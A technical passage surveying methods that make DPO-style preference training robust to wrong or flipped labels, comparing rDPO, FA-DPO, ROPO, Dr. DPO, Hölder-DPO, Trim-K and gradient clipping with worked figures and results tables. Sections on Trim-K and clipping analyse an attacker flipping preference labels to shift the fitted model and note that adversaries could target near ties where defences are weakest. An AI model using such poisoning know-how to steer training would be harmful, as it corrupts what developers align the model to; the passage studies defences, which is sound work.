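Both losses apply a single ε to every comparison. Selection rules that target near-ties tend to pick pairs that are easily mislabelled, so the selected queries are unlikely to have the same error rate as the pool. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this kind of noise by flipping labels more often for closely matched items and almost never for clear-cut ones, and describes it as more realistic than a uniform rate.

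With rDPO, the effect of a wrong ε depends on whether it is too low or too high. Suppose a developer estimates an error rate of 10% on randomly drawn pairs, but labellers get 30% of the selected ones wrong. For a pair with a true preference probability of 0.9, rDPO then fits 0.7, which corrects too little. Now suppose the developer assumes 30% and the true rate on some easy pairs is 5%. For the same preference probability of 0.9, the formula gives a fitted probability of 1.4, which is impossible, so the margin grows for as long as training continues. A dataset that mixes hard selected queries with easier ones can have both problems at once, and no single ε fixes them.

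Labellers often disagree about real near ties, and the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for this through σ(z). If the developer sets ε from the rate of disagreement on the selected queries, rDPO corrects for the same disagreement a second time.

*Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) works out how much smoothing each pair should have. It treats the gradient from one label as an estimate of the average gradient over many labels on the same pair. Without smoothing, the estimate is unbiased but noisy. With smoothing of one half, the label no longer affects the estimate, so it has no noise. The smoothing level that minimises the expected squared error is 2p(1 − p), where p is the true preference probability. This is about 0.02 for p = 0.99, 0.18 for p = 0.9, and 0.5 for an exact tie.

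Applied to near-tie queries, this rule limits a single label's influence by mostly discarding the label. A smoothing level of 0.45 leaves c at 0.1, so flipped and correct labels alike have a tenth of their usual influence. That is reasonable if the outputs really are about equally good. But p is unknown, so the practical method of Huang and colleagues groups pairs by the model's own prediction and sets each group's smoothing to the rate at which its labels contradict the model. A pair with a prediction of 0.5 only because the training data contained nothing similar falls in the same group as the true ties, and its label gets the same small weight.

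### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary with the content of the comparison. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the exact probability of the recorded label under random flips, with a separate rate ε_x for each pair:

−log[(1 − ε_x)σ(z) + ε_xσ(−z)].

A logistic regression predicts ε_x from the two outputs' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implicit rewards. Each feature is an average or an absolute difference, so swapping the outputs doesn't change it. Training first warms up the flip model and then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

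The weight on a label is the DPO weight times (1 − 2ε_x)p/[(1 − 2ε_x)p + ε_x], where ε_x is the estimated flip rate and p = σ(z) is the predicted probability of the recorded label at margin z. The weight is zero when ε_x is one half and changes sign above that, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded label. At a margin of −2, the DPO weight of 0.88 falls to 0.43 if ε_x is 0.1 and to 0.12 if it is 0.3.

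Unlike cDPO and rDPO, this loss can change the balance between labels. At a near tie, a flip shifts the gradient by (1 − 2ε_x)βv, which is 0.4βv for a pair with an estimated flip rate of 0.3 and 0.9βv for one with a rate of 0.05. Pairs with lower estimated rates therefore have more influence on any parameters that both kinds of pair affect. If every label in a direction has the same estimated rate, however, the curvature shrinks as well, and the best fit is the same as rDPO's. Correctly estimating a high flip rate for the only query in a direction therefore does not protect the fit from a wrong label.

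Xu and colleagues tested the method on labels that they flipped according to features of the pair. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test comparisons for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
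| 30% | 55.4 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

rDPO does better than DPO up to 30% and then falls below chance. In the IMDb experiment, a 40% flip rate had cost it nothing. The tasks differ, but so does the noise, and the noise is a likely cause. Here a pair was flipped only if a simulated flip model gave it a probability above 0.8, so some kinds of pair had nearly all their labels reversed and others almost none. Within the reversed group most labels are wrong, and rDPO amplifies the majority.

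FA-DPO's lead probably overstates what it would achieve with human labellers. The simulated flips came from a logistic model of pair features, and FA-DPO fitted a logistic model to length features that predicted the flips well. Its estimated flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the actual ones. FA-DPO was more accurate at a 40% flip rate than at 10%, which suggests that its flip model had learned to reverse whole groups of labels. Human mistakes may not follow such a simple rule, and Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that FA-DPO is consistent only if its model of the flip probability is correct.

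They also prove a limit on how well any method can detect a flip from a single label. Suppose the true margin z of a pair is known and its label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible test is then wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|z|). That is about 1 in 400 at a margin of 6 and 12% at a margin of 2. At an exact tie it is one half, so the label carries no information about whether someone flipped it. A near-tie rule fills the dataset with labels that carry little of this information, so a developer who wants to find the mistakes among them needs other evidence, such as a pattern in which kinds of pair are mislabelled or a second labeller's judgement.

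## What happens when a loss discounts labels the model finds surprising?

Under DPO, a label that contradicts a confident model gets nearly full weight (0.98 at a margin of −4 and almost exactly 1 at −10). Several newer losses instead reduce the weight as the recorded label becomes less plausible. This can cut the influence of one wrong label about tenfold in a direction with many labels that mostly agree, but it can make that influence larger than under DPO when the labels are evenly split.

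### Bounded and redescending influence

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply the idea of a redescending loss to DPO. They mix a very small share of flipped labels into clean data and calculate how far the fitted parameters move. They then let the reward grow without limit for the output that a flipped label marks as worse, so that label's margin goes to −∞. A loss is redescending if the flipped label's influence falls to zero in this limit.

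How a loss treats surprising labels depends on its weight, −ℓ′(z), at very negative margins. For DPO, cDPO and rDPO, the weight approaches the target t from the previous section, so all three losses bound a flipped label's influence but none is redescending. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, doesn't bound that influence, because its weight keeps growing as the margin moves away from a target value. Fujisawa and colleagues also put a fifth loss, Dr. DPO, in the bounded group, but that result is incorrect for a reason given below.

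### Four closely related losses

The simplest redescending loss for comparisons is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), which is the probability the model gives to the opposite label. Its weight, σ(z)σ(−z), peaks at 0.25 for a tie and falls on both sides, to 0.018 at a margin of 4 or −4.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, add the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss:

[4α/(1 + α)²] × [−log σ(z) + ασ(−z)].

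The weight on a label is then [4α/(1 + α)²] σ(−z)[1 + ασ(z)], where the leading constant sets the maximum weight to 1. ROPO's main experiments use α = 14. As the margin falls, the weight drops from its maximum but levels off at 4α/(1 + α)², or about 0.25, because the DPO part's contribution doesn't shrink. The weight under ROPO's full loss is therefore bounded, and only the sigmoid part of the loss is redescending.

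Liang and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the sigmoid part of their loss. If labels flip at random at a rate below one half, the best fit under the sigmoid loss is the same as it would be without noise. That fit gives a probability of 1 to whichever output most labellers prefer, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. They keep some of the DPO loss partly because it produces softer probabilities.

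Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extend this guarantee to every loss for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. Let z be the margin for the correct label. Averaging over random flips at rate ε gives

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

With a symmetric loss, the expected loss on noisy labels is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so noise doesn't change which parameters are best. Unlike rDPO, a symmetric loss needs no estimate of ε. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, for the common symmetric losses, the best-fitting reward ranks outputs in their true order. A policy trained on that reward then has a higher expected true reward than the reference model.

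The proof assumes unlimited data, a dataset in which every possible pair can appear, and label flips that don't depend on the content of the pair. Active selection makes all three assumptions less realistic. It uses few labels, concentrates them on certain pairs, and often chooses near ties, which Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge are more likely to be mislabelled.

Symmetry alone doesn't limit a single label's influence. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is symmetric, but its weight is 1 at every margin. The ramp loss is also symmetric, and its weight is 1/2 for margins between −1 and 1 and zero outside that range.

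Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO, comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. It replaces the average loss with a soft minimum:

−β′ log mean[σ(z)^(1/β′)].

Dr. DPO multiplies a label's DPO weight, σ(−z), by σ(z)^(1/β′) divided by the mean of σ(z)^(1/β′) over the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains only two recorded labels, and the model gives them log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1.0. At the default β′ = 1, Dr. DPO multiplies their DPO weights by 1.42 and 0.58. At β′ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 2 and 0, so the less plausible label has almost no effect. When β′ is very large, Dr. DPO approaches ordinary DPO.

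Wu and colleagues derive the Dr. DPO loss from distributionally robust optimisation, which usually trains a model against the least favourable reweighting of the data. Dr. DPO instead uses the reweighting that the model already fits best, among those close to the original data. Their theorem bounds the loss under a reweighted distribution by the Dr. DPO loss plus an error term that shrinks as the dataset grows. They interpret that distribution as one in which the labels are correct, but the weights come from the model's own predictions, so this is true only if the model is mostly right. The theorem also doesn't bound how far one label can move the fit.

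At β′ = 1, minimising −log mean[σ(z)] is the same as minimising the mean of σ(−z). Dr. DPO at its default setting therefore has the same best fit as the sigmoid loss, and it is redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that it isn't, because their proof divides each flipped label's weight by an average over flipped labels only, which shrinks along with the weight. The gradient that Wu and colleagues derive instead divides by an average over all the data, which stays well above zero. The redescending property can weaken if a training program computes the average within small batches. In a batch of one comparison, the weight equals the average, so their ratio is always 1 and Dr. DPO is the same as DPO.

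Fujisawa and colleagues propose a loss of their own, Hölder-DPO, which for one comparison is

−(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ + γσ(z)^(1+γ).

The loss is provably redescending if the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly. In the analysis, a flipped label has weight σ(z)^γσ(−z), which is the Dr. DPO weight with γ = 1/β′, apart from the shared divisor.

The loss they use in training discounts surprising labels more steeply. The second term in the theory is an integral over all possible comparisons, which they approximate with an average over the training data. Differentiating the result gives a weight of γ(1 + γ)σ(z)^γσ(−z)². At their default, γ = 2, the losses for the two possible labels always add to −1, so this version is also symmetric and the guarantee about random flips applies to it too.

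To handle a large share of wrong labels, Fujisawa and colleagues add a "tail" assumption that the average of σ(z)^γ over flipped labels is close to zero under the true model. With γ = 2, a flipped label contributes 0.0003 if the pair's true score difference is 4, and 0.014 if it is 2. At an exact tie, the value is 0.25 whether or not the label is flipped. The assumption fits mistakes on clear-cut pairs, but a set of near-tie queries violates it.

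### What one flip can still do

The table shows how much a flip changes the gradient, in units of βv.

| Loss | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.035 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 1.99 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Hölder-DPO as trained, γ = 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

In each row, the fall from left to right matters much more than the overall scale. Under the sigmoid loss, flipping the label of a pair with a margin of 4 has 7% of the effect on the gradient that it has at a tie. The figure is 19% for ROPO and 0.5% for Hölder-DPO.

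Near ties, one label can still move the fitted parameter a long way despite the smaller gradient shift, because these losses also remove the curvature that resists it. The curvature of the sigmoid loss is σ(z)σ(−z)[σ(z) − σ(−z)], which is zero at a tie, where the curvature of DPO is greatest. Without a penalty, fitting the sigmoid loss to labels in one direction is equivalent to taking a majority vote. If eleven labels split 6–5, the best-fitting parameter is +∞, and flipping one label in the majority sends it to −∞. If they split 9–2, the parameter stays at +∞ when any one label is flipped.

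A penalty keeps the parameter finite. The next table uses λ = 1, β = 1 and a reference value of 0, as in the earlier examples, and shows how far the parameter moves when one majority label flips.

| Labels in the direction | DPO | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Ten, split 5–5 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Ten, split 9–1 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| A hundred, split 98–2 | 0.16 | 0.017 |

Evenly split labels hold the parameter in place under DPO but barely do so under the sigmoid loss, because labels on opposite sides cancel. The sigmoid loss does far better than DPO in the last row, where the labels already agree and a wrong one stands out.

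### Which selected labels get discounted

These losses do little to discount wrong labels more than correct ones when the query rule picks near ties, because every label on a tied pair gets the same weight. If the labels in the pair's direction are evenly split, a wrong one also moves the fit further than it would under DPO. If the pair is nearly tied only because the model is poorly trained, and labellers agree, the margin grows as correct labels arrive and the loss discounts a later mistake.

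The discount has a much larger effect under selection rules that seek large margins. Whether it helps depends on how often the model is right. With the 5% labelling error rate from the earlier example, if the model orders 98% of the selected pairs correctly, most labels that contradict it are mistakes, so the discount removes more harm than good. If the model orders only 80% correctly, the discount suppresses almost five useful corrections for every mistake.

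The discount also undermines the reason for choosing such pairs, which is that a label contradicting the model would cause a large update. A symmetric redescending loss gives the label a small weight whichever way the labeller answers, so the developer has paid for a query that can barely change the model.

Coverage rules cause a different problem. They choose pairs that point in new directions, where the margin usually starts near zero, so the loss doesn't discount the label and training fits the model to it. In the one-label row of the table above, the parameter settles at 0.25 in favour of whatever the labeller recorded, so a wrong label looks slightly more plausible than the correct one. Redescending is defined by a label's influence at a fit to clean data, where a flipped label already looks implausible. When the only label in a direction is wrong, the data can't produce such a fit.

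### When the model is wrong first

All these losses treat the model's prediction as evidence about the label. At the start of DPO training, the prediction provides no such evidence because the policy is a copy of the reference model and every margin is zero. The first labels therefore get equal weight, and they determine which later labels will look implausible.

Suppose a few early mistakes leave the model with a margin of −4 for the correct answer to some kind of comparison. A correct label then has a weight of 0.98 under DPO but 0.018 under the sigmoid loss, about 56 times less. ROPO recovers faster than the sigmoid loss because its DPO part, which stops it from being redescending, keeps the weight at 0.31. That is 31% of ROPO's maximum weight, while the sigmoid loss keeps only 7% of its own maximum.

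Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss can separate clean labels from flipped ones even before training has converged. With 30% of labels flipped and true preferences of 60%, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of its own best fit for DPO to give a clean label a lower loss than a flipped one. For the sigmoid loss, they only need to be within 50 points.

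That comparison is less favourable than it looks. The two losses have different best fits, and coming within 50 points of a probability of 0 or 1 only requires putting the pair in the right order. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so they rank labels identically for any given model, and any advantage has to come from training a better model. There is some evidence that ROPO does this. With Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, flipped labels made up 60% of the highest-loss fifth of the data under ROPO, against about 34% under DPO.

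One remedy is a warm start, in which a developer trains with the ordinary DPO loss on randomly chosen comparisons and switches to a redescending loss only when the model orders held-out pairs reliably. This keeps a badly wrong model from discounting later correct labels, but the first labels still have their full influence, so they are the most worth checking with a second labeller.

More elaborate weighting schemes don't fully avoid the problem. *RE-PO* alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and reweighting the data accordingly. Its guarantee that it recovers the labellers' true reliability assumes perfect calibration, which a model trained on a few early queries is unlikely to have. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weighting function using a second, outer objective. This removes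 the fixed link between margin and weight, but the result depends on whether the outer objective can tell good labels from bad.

### Results under random flips

In the most direct test of the losses themselves, Nishimori and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with rewards that depended on the digit, and flipped labels at random. With 40% flipped, the logistic loss ordered 58.3% of test pairs correctly, the sigmoid loss 68.8% and the ramp loss 70.8%. The unhinged loss reached 61.6%, although it has the same guarantee about random flips as the sigmoid and ramp losses. It was also well behind the other losses when no labels were flipped. This suggests that both the fading weight and the symmetry matter in practice.

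The gains were smaller on language models. The same researchers trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o-mini to judge its responses against reference responses. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 55.5% for DPO, 58.4% for ROPO's loss alone and 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. It was 55.2% for rDPO, even though rDPO was given the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss also led DPO without added flips, by 63.3% to 60.3%, and that gap is more than half the size of its lead at 40%.

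Liang and colleagues tested the complete ROPO system, which trains with the combined loss, removes the 20% of comparisons with the highest losses, and generates new responses to their prompts. The table gives win rates for Mistral-7B, judged by GPT-4, against an older OpenAI model on UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summaries on TL;DR.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
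|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

Sixteen points of ROPO's large lead on TL;DR appear without any added noise. ROPO also trains on newly generated responses, which the other methods don't have. Liang and colleagues separated the effects of its components only on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, the combined loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. They call filtering the most effective part, but in these results the loss contributes about twice as much. Without added flips, the combined loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, at 89.2% against 90.6%.

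To test Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset and measured how often the model agreed with the test labels. With 40% of training labels flipped, accuracy was 55.2% for DPO, 57.1% for rDPO and 58.8% for Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, is harder to interpret because it rose from 56.7% with no added flips to 61.7% with 40% flipped. More noise shouldn't improve a model, so small differences in these win rates are weak evidence.

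Fujisawa and colleagues compared Hölder-DPO with Dr. DPO. On OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, they flipped 40% of the training labels and measured GPT-4 win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. DPO scored 58.0%, rDPO 57.4%, Dr. DPO 60.6% and Hölder-DPO 63.1%. The order was the same for the 12-billion-parameter NeMo model, where Hölder-DPO reached 64.7% and DPO 60.2%.

In all these experiments, the label flips were random and the researchers didn't choose comparisons actively. An adversary could target near ties, where the discount is weakest.

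### Finding the wrong labels

Hölder-DPO also offers a way to find mistakes. After training, it estimates the share of correct labels as

mean(p) × Σp^γ / Σp^(1+γ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each recorded label. If every correct label had p = 1 and every flipped one p = 0, this would equal the true share exactly. The method then flags the labels with the lowest p, as many as the estimate implies are wrong.

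Fujisawa and colleagues tested this on the IMDb task with GPT-2 Large and 10,000 training comparisons, 40% of them flipped. At the default γ = 2, the method flagged 24% of labels as wrong, and 93% of those were, so it found only about 55% of the flipped labels. At γ = 6, it flagged 41%, and 83% of those were wrong, so it found about 86% of the flipped labels. A developer who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which setting to use. As in the earlier IMDb experiment, the researchers had removed the near ties, so the test left out the hardest cases.

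Near ties can distort the estimate even when no labels have been flipped. Suppose half the comparisons are exact ties with p = 0.5 and the other half are clear, correctly labelled pairs with p = 0.98. With γ = 2, the formula gives an estimate of 16% wrong labels, and the method flags ties. More generally, *PLC-DPO* (2026) notes that several robust methods, including rDPO, Dr. DPO and ROPO, don't deal explicitly with uninformative pairs, which are neither clean nor flipped but carry no preference.

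This makes one of the main results hard to interpret. Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset were wrong, even with no labels deliberately flipped. Many of the flagged examples that Fujisawa and colleagues examined involved harmful requests that a model should refuse, but both responses provided information. Some of that 25% may therefore be pairs with no good answer, on which labellers would disagree anyway.

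Removing the flagged comparisons still improved every method tested, and both DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. In an active run, the developer could send flagged pairs to a second labeller instead of discarding them. The extra query would probably correct a confident mistake, but on a near tie it would mostly add another label that is close to random.

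## Do trimming and gradient clipping cap a label's influence?

Trimming and clipping limit how much a comparison can add to the gradient, but they don't reliably limit how far it can move the fitted model, which also depends on how many other labels cover the same direction. Trimming can also discard the pairs that active selection chose to label. Adding random noise to clipped gradients caps a label's influence in every direction, but the noise obscures most of what can be learned from a few labels.

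### Trimming by loss

Trimming by loss drops the comparisons whose recorded labels have the lowest probability under the current model. ROPO's filtering step works this way. Like the redescending losses, trimming misses a wrong label when the comparison is a near tie or when no other comparison lies in the same direction.

Liang and colleagues found that flipped and clean labels had similar DPO losses, and that the gap between them narrowed as training went on. If a developer waits for a better model before trimming, that model may therefore have already learned the flipped labels.

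Some methods use similar evidence to correct a label instead of dropping it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes PerpCorrect as looking for wrong labels by comparing how improbable the two outputs are under a language model. *PLC-DPO* uses the margin to treat each pair as clean, flipped or tied, which gives it a category for pairs that trimming by loss can't classify. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

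### Trimming by potential impact

Trim-K, from Yang and colleagues, chooses which comparisons to remove without using their labels. It scores each comparison by β‖v‖, the size of the change that flipping its label would make to the gradient. It then removes the K highest-scoring comparisons and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. Flipping a label reverses v without changing its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't change which comparisons Trim-K removes.

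Suppose a dataset has 950 randomly chosen pairs with ‖v‖ = 0.5 and 50 actively selected pairs with ‖v‖ = 2, β is 1, and an attacker can flip up to 50 labels. Without a defence, flipping the selected pairs can change the average gradient by 50 × 2/1,000 = 0.1. Trim-K with K = 50 removes those pairs. The attacker can then flip only 50 of the others, which changes the average by at most 50 × 0.5/950, or about 0.026.

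For a dataset of N pairs, this surviving attack effect is at most Kδ(K)/(N − K), where δ(K) is the largest score among the retained pairs. The full bound adds a second term for the bias from discarding clean data. Yang and colleagues show that this bias is at most [Kδ(K) + S]/N, where S is the sum of the K removed scores. In the example, the second term is 0.125 and the full bound is about 0.151.

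This is worse than the 0.1 that the attacker could cause with no defence. The same holds for every dataset, because the bound always includes S/N, and K flips can't change the undefended gradient by more than S/N. Trimming helps only when the actual bias is well below its bound. The bias is zero if the removed pairs have the same average clean gradient as the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank methods.

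The softer version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the K highest-scoring ones, giving the r-th highest a weight of exp[−(K + 1 − r)/τ]. It reproduces Trim-K when τ is very small and DPO when τ is very large. With τ = 20 in the example, the weights on the 50 selected pairs range from 0.08 to 0.95. The attack's remaining effect is then at most about 0.042, compared with 0.026 under hard trimming and 0.1 without trimming.

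Both guarantees hold only if K is at least the true number of flips. If the attacker flips 100 labels in the example and the developer assumes 50, the remaining effect under hard trimming can reach 0.053, twice the guaranteed limit. Choosing a high K for safety discards more correct labels.

### From the gradient to the fitted model

Yang and colleagues also need the loss to be curved to bound how far the parameters move. If the average loss on the retained pairs has a curvature of at least μ in every trained direction, and the gradient error is at most Δ, the attacked run stays within Δ/μ of a clean DPO run at every step of gradient descent. On a flat loss, a constant gradient error would push the two runs further apart at each step, without limit.

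Trimming long pairs also removes curvature, which grows with the square of a pair's length. If all the pairs in the example point in the same direction and are near ties, the average curvature is 0.109 before trimming and 0.0625 after. To first order, 50 flips can move the fit by about 0.91 without trimming and 0.42 with it. Trimming therefore cuts the attacker's effect on the gradient by almost three quarters, but the effect on the fit by only a little over half, even before counting the bias.

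The guaranteed μ must allow for the lower curvature at large margins. If β = 1, feature vectors have length at most 1, and parameters stay within a distance of 2 of the reference, margins can reach 4. The guarantee is then about fourteen times looser than the curvature at a tie would give.

The regularised variants add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the average loss. If training stays within distance R of θ_ref, the guarantee becomes (Δ + λR)/(μ + λ). The λR term appears because the penalty pulls the model away from the clean DPO fit even when every label is correct. The new guarantee is a weighted average of R and the old guarantee, Δ/μ, so the penalty improves the guarantee only if Δ/μ is larger than R.

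### Short pairs with high influence

The Trim-K score contains the length of v but not H⁻¹, so it ignores how much the other labels resist a change. Suppose the B pairs in the earlier dataset (1,000 near ties in direction A and ten in direction B) are half as long as the A pairs. Trim-K with K = 10 then removes ten A labels and keeps every B label, even though one flip moves the parameter by 0.8 in B and by 0.004 in A. Shortening the B pairs doubles their shift from 0.4 to 0.8, because halving v halves the push from a flip but cuts the curvature to a quarter.

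Trimming by leverage instead would find the B labels, but removing all ten would leave no data about direction B, so the model would keep the reference value. Removing only five would halve the curvature in B, and flipping one of the remaining labels would then move the parameter about twice as far as before.

### What happens to the selected pairs

In the example with 950 random pairs and 50 selected ones, Trim-K removes exactly the labels that the selection rule chose. These labels make up 5% of the dataset but supply 46% of the curvature if all the pairs are near ties in one direction.

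A D-optimal rule tends to produce this conflict. Adding a near tie multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by 1 + (β²/4)vᵀH⁻¹v, so doubling the length of v quadruples the second term. Of two near ties in the same direction, the rule picks the one with the longer v, which is also the one Trim-K removes first. Rules that favour large margins also tend to pick long vectors, because the margin is proportional to the length of v. Near-tie rules tend to pick short vectors, so Trim-K is less likely to discard their choices.

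Trimming doesn't reduce the attacker's influence if selection fills the dataset with equally long pairs. With 1,000 pairs of length 2 and K = 50, the attacker can change the average gradient by 0.1 before trimming and 0.105 after it, because the same 50 flips are now averaged over 950 pairs.

Since the score doesn't depend on the label, a developer can calculate it before paying for the label. Excluding high-scoring pairs then avoids wasted purchases, but it spends the budget on less informative questions. Another option is to buy three labels for each high-scoring pair and keep the majority answer, so an attacker must flip two labels to reverse it.

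### Letting a fixed share of labels be wrong

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) limits how many labels the model may contradict without deciding in advance which ones. It uses a form of DPO to fine-tune robot-control policies. A parameter setting matches a label if it puts the label's two outputs in the recorded order. If the method accepted only settings that match every label, a single wrong label would exclude the right setting. *RoDiF* instead accepts any setting that matches at least a share 1 − γ of the labels. The right setting is therefore still accepted if no more than a share γ of the labels is wrong, even if an adversary chose the errors.

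But many wrong settings can also remain acceptable. With 1,010 labels and γ = 0.05, the model may contradict 50 of them, including all ten in direction B. Neither a flipped label nor the correct labels in that direction then affect which settings are acceptable. Honest disagreement also counts towards the limit. If labellers choose the slightly worse output on 40% of a dataset of near ties, γ has to be at least 0.4 to allow for those choices.

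For training, Vatsa and colleagues replace each vote with a smooth one, σ(z). Without scaling constants, their loss is −log σ(V − (1 − γ)N), where V is the sum of the smooth votes. Its gradient weights each label by σ(z)σ(−z), as the sigmoid loss does, times a factor that all labels share. That factor falls towards zero once V passes (1 − γ)N, so the method is in effect a sigmoid loss with a stopping rule. Labels keep the same weights relative to one another as under the sigmoid loss.

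Random flips reduced the method's performance only slightly. On a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, the robot passed on the preferred side in 88% of runs with clean labels and 84% with 30% of labels flipped. The best of three rival methods reached 69% and 71%. However, Vatsa and colleagues set γ on this task using the true flip rate, and they found that γ should match or slightly exceed that rate. They also built the dataset from every pairing of preferred and rejected trajectories. Each trajectory therefore appears in many comparisons, and many correct labels oppose each flipped one, a redundancy that active selection tries to avoid.

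### Clipping a batch or a single comparison

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient vector longer than a threshold C to length C and keeps its direction. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual form, which averages the gradients over a batch and then clips the average. If the average has length 3 and C is 1, every comparison's contribution shrinks to a third, so a flipped label's share of the update stays the same.

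Per-example clipping limits each comparison's gradient before averaging. In log-linear DPO, that gradient has length βσ(−z)‖v‖, which is at most β‖v‖. With β = 0.1 and features no longer than 1, the length is at most 0.2, so a threshold of 1 has no effect. A lower threshold matters only when v is long or the label is implausible. With β = 1 and C = 0.6, clipping never affects pairs with ‖v‖ = 0.5, and it affects pairs with ‖v‖ = 1 only when the model gives the label a probability below 0.4. Clipping therefore leaves short pairs in sparse directions unchanged, as does Trim-K.

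For pairs of equal length, per-example clipping has the same effect as changing the loss. The DPO loss becomes a straight line wherever its slope would exceed the cap, which statisticians call a Huberised loss. Treating wrong labels as rare outliers, as the robust method R3M does, can lead to the same loss. The standard approach adds a separate offset to each margin, with a penalty proportional to the offset's size. Choosing the best offset for each label then gives the DPO loss with its weight capped at the penalty rate.

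A low cap on a label's weight can make a single label more influential. DPO gives each label a weight of one half at a tie, so a cap above one half has no effect there. A cap below one half makes the weights constant around a tie, which removes the curvature there. Suppose ten labels in one direction split 6–4, with β = 1, pairs of length 1 and no penalty. Under DPO the fitted margin is 0.41, and flipping one of the six majority labels moves it to 0. With a cap of 0.25, the fitted margin is 1.61 before the flip. After the flip, every margin between −1.10 and 1.10 fits equally well, and even a tiny penalty puts it at 0. With that penalty, the flip moves the margin about four times as far as under DPO.

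### Why ordinary clipping isn't robust to noise

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, proved that Huberised losses offer no general protection even against random label flips. For any cap, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but on which the best fit is no better than guessing once random noise is added. This happens because a Huberised loss is still convex, so even a very implausible label continues to influence the fit. Menon and colleagues compare this with a known weakness of Huber's loss in regression, where a few high-leverage points can dominate the fit. Log-linear DPO is a logistic regression on feature differences, so the result applies there too. They add that real data may be less difficult than their example.

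Their remedy instead caps the loss's slope with respect to p, the model's probability for the recorded label. The DPO loss is −log p, so this slope has size 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Capping the slope at a number a > 1 leaves the loss unchanged when p is above 1/a and makes it a straight line in p below that. With a = 2, a label at a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.035 instead of DPO's 0.98. This "partially Huberised" loss is therefore redescending.

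The table compares the two kinds of clipping for pairs of length 1, with β = 1 and a penalty of λ = 1 that pulls the parameter towards 0. It shows how far the parameter moves when one label flips. Where the labels are unevenly split, the flipped label is one of the majority.

| Labels in the direction | DPO | Gradient clipped at 0.6 | Slope in p capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
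| Ten, split 5–5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| A hundred, split 98–2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.025 |

Neither kind protects against a wrong label that is the only label in its direction. In the other two rows, capping the slope in p gives the same pattern as the sigmoid loss.

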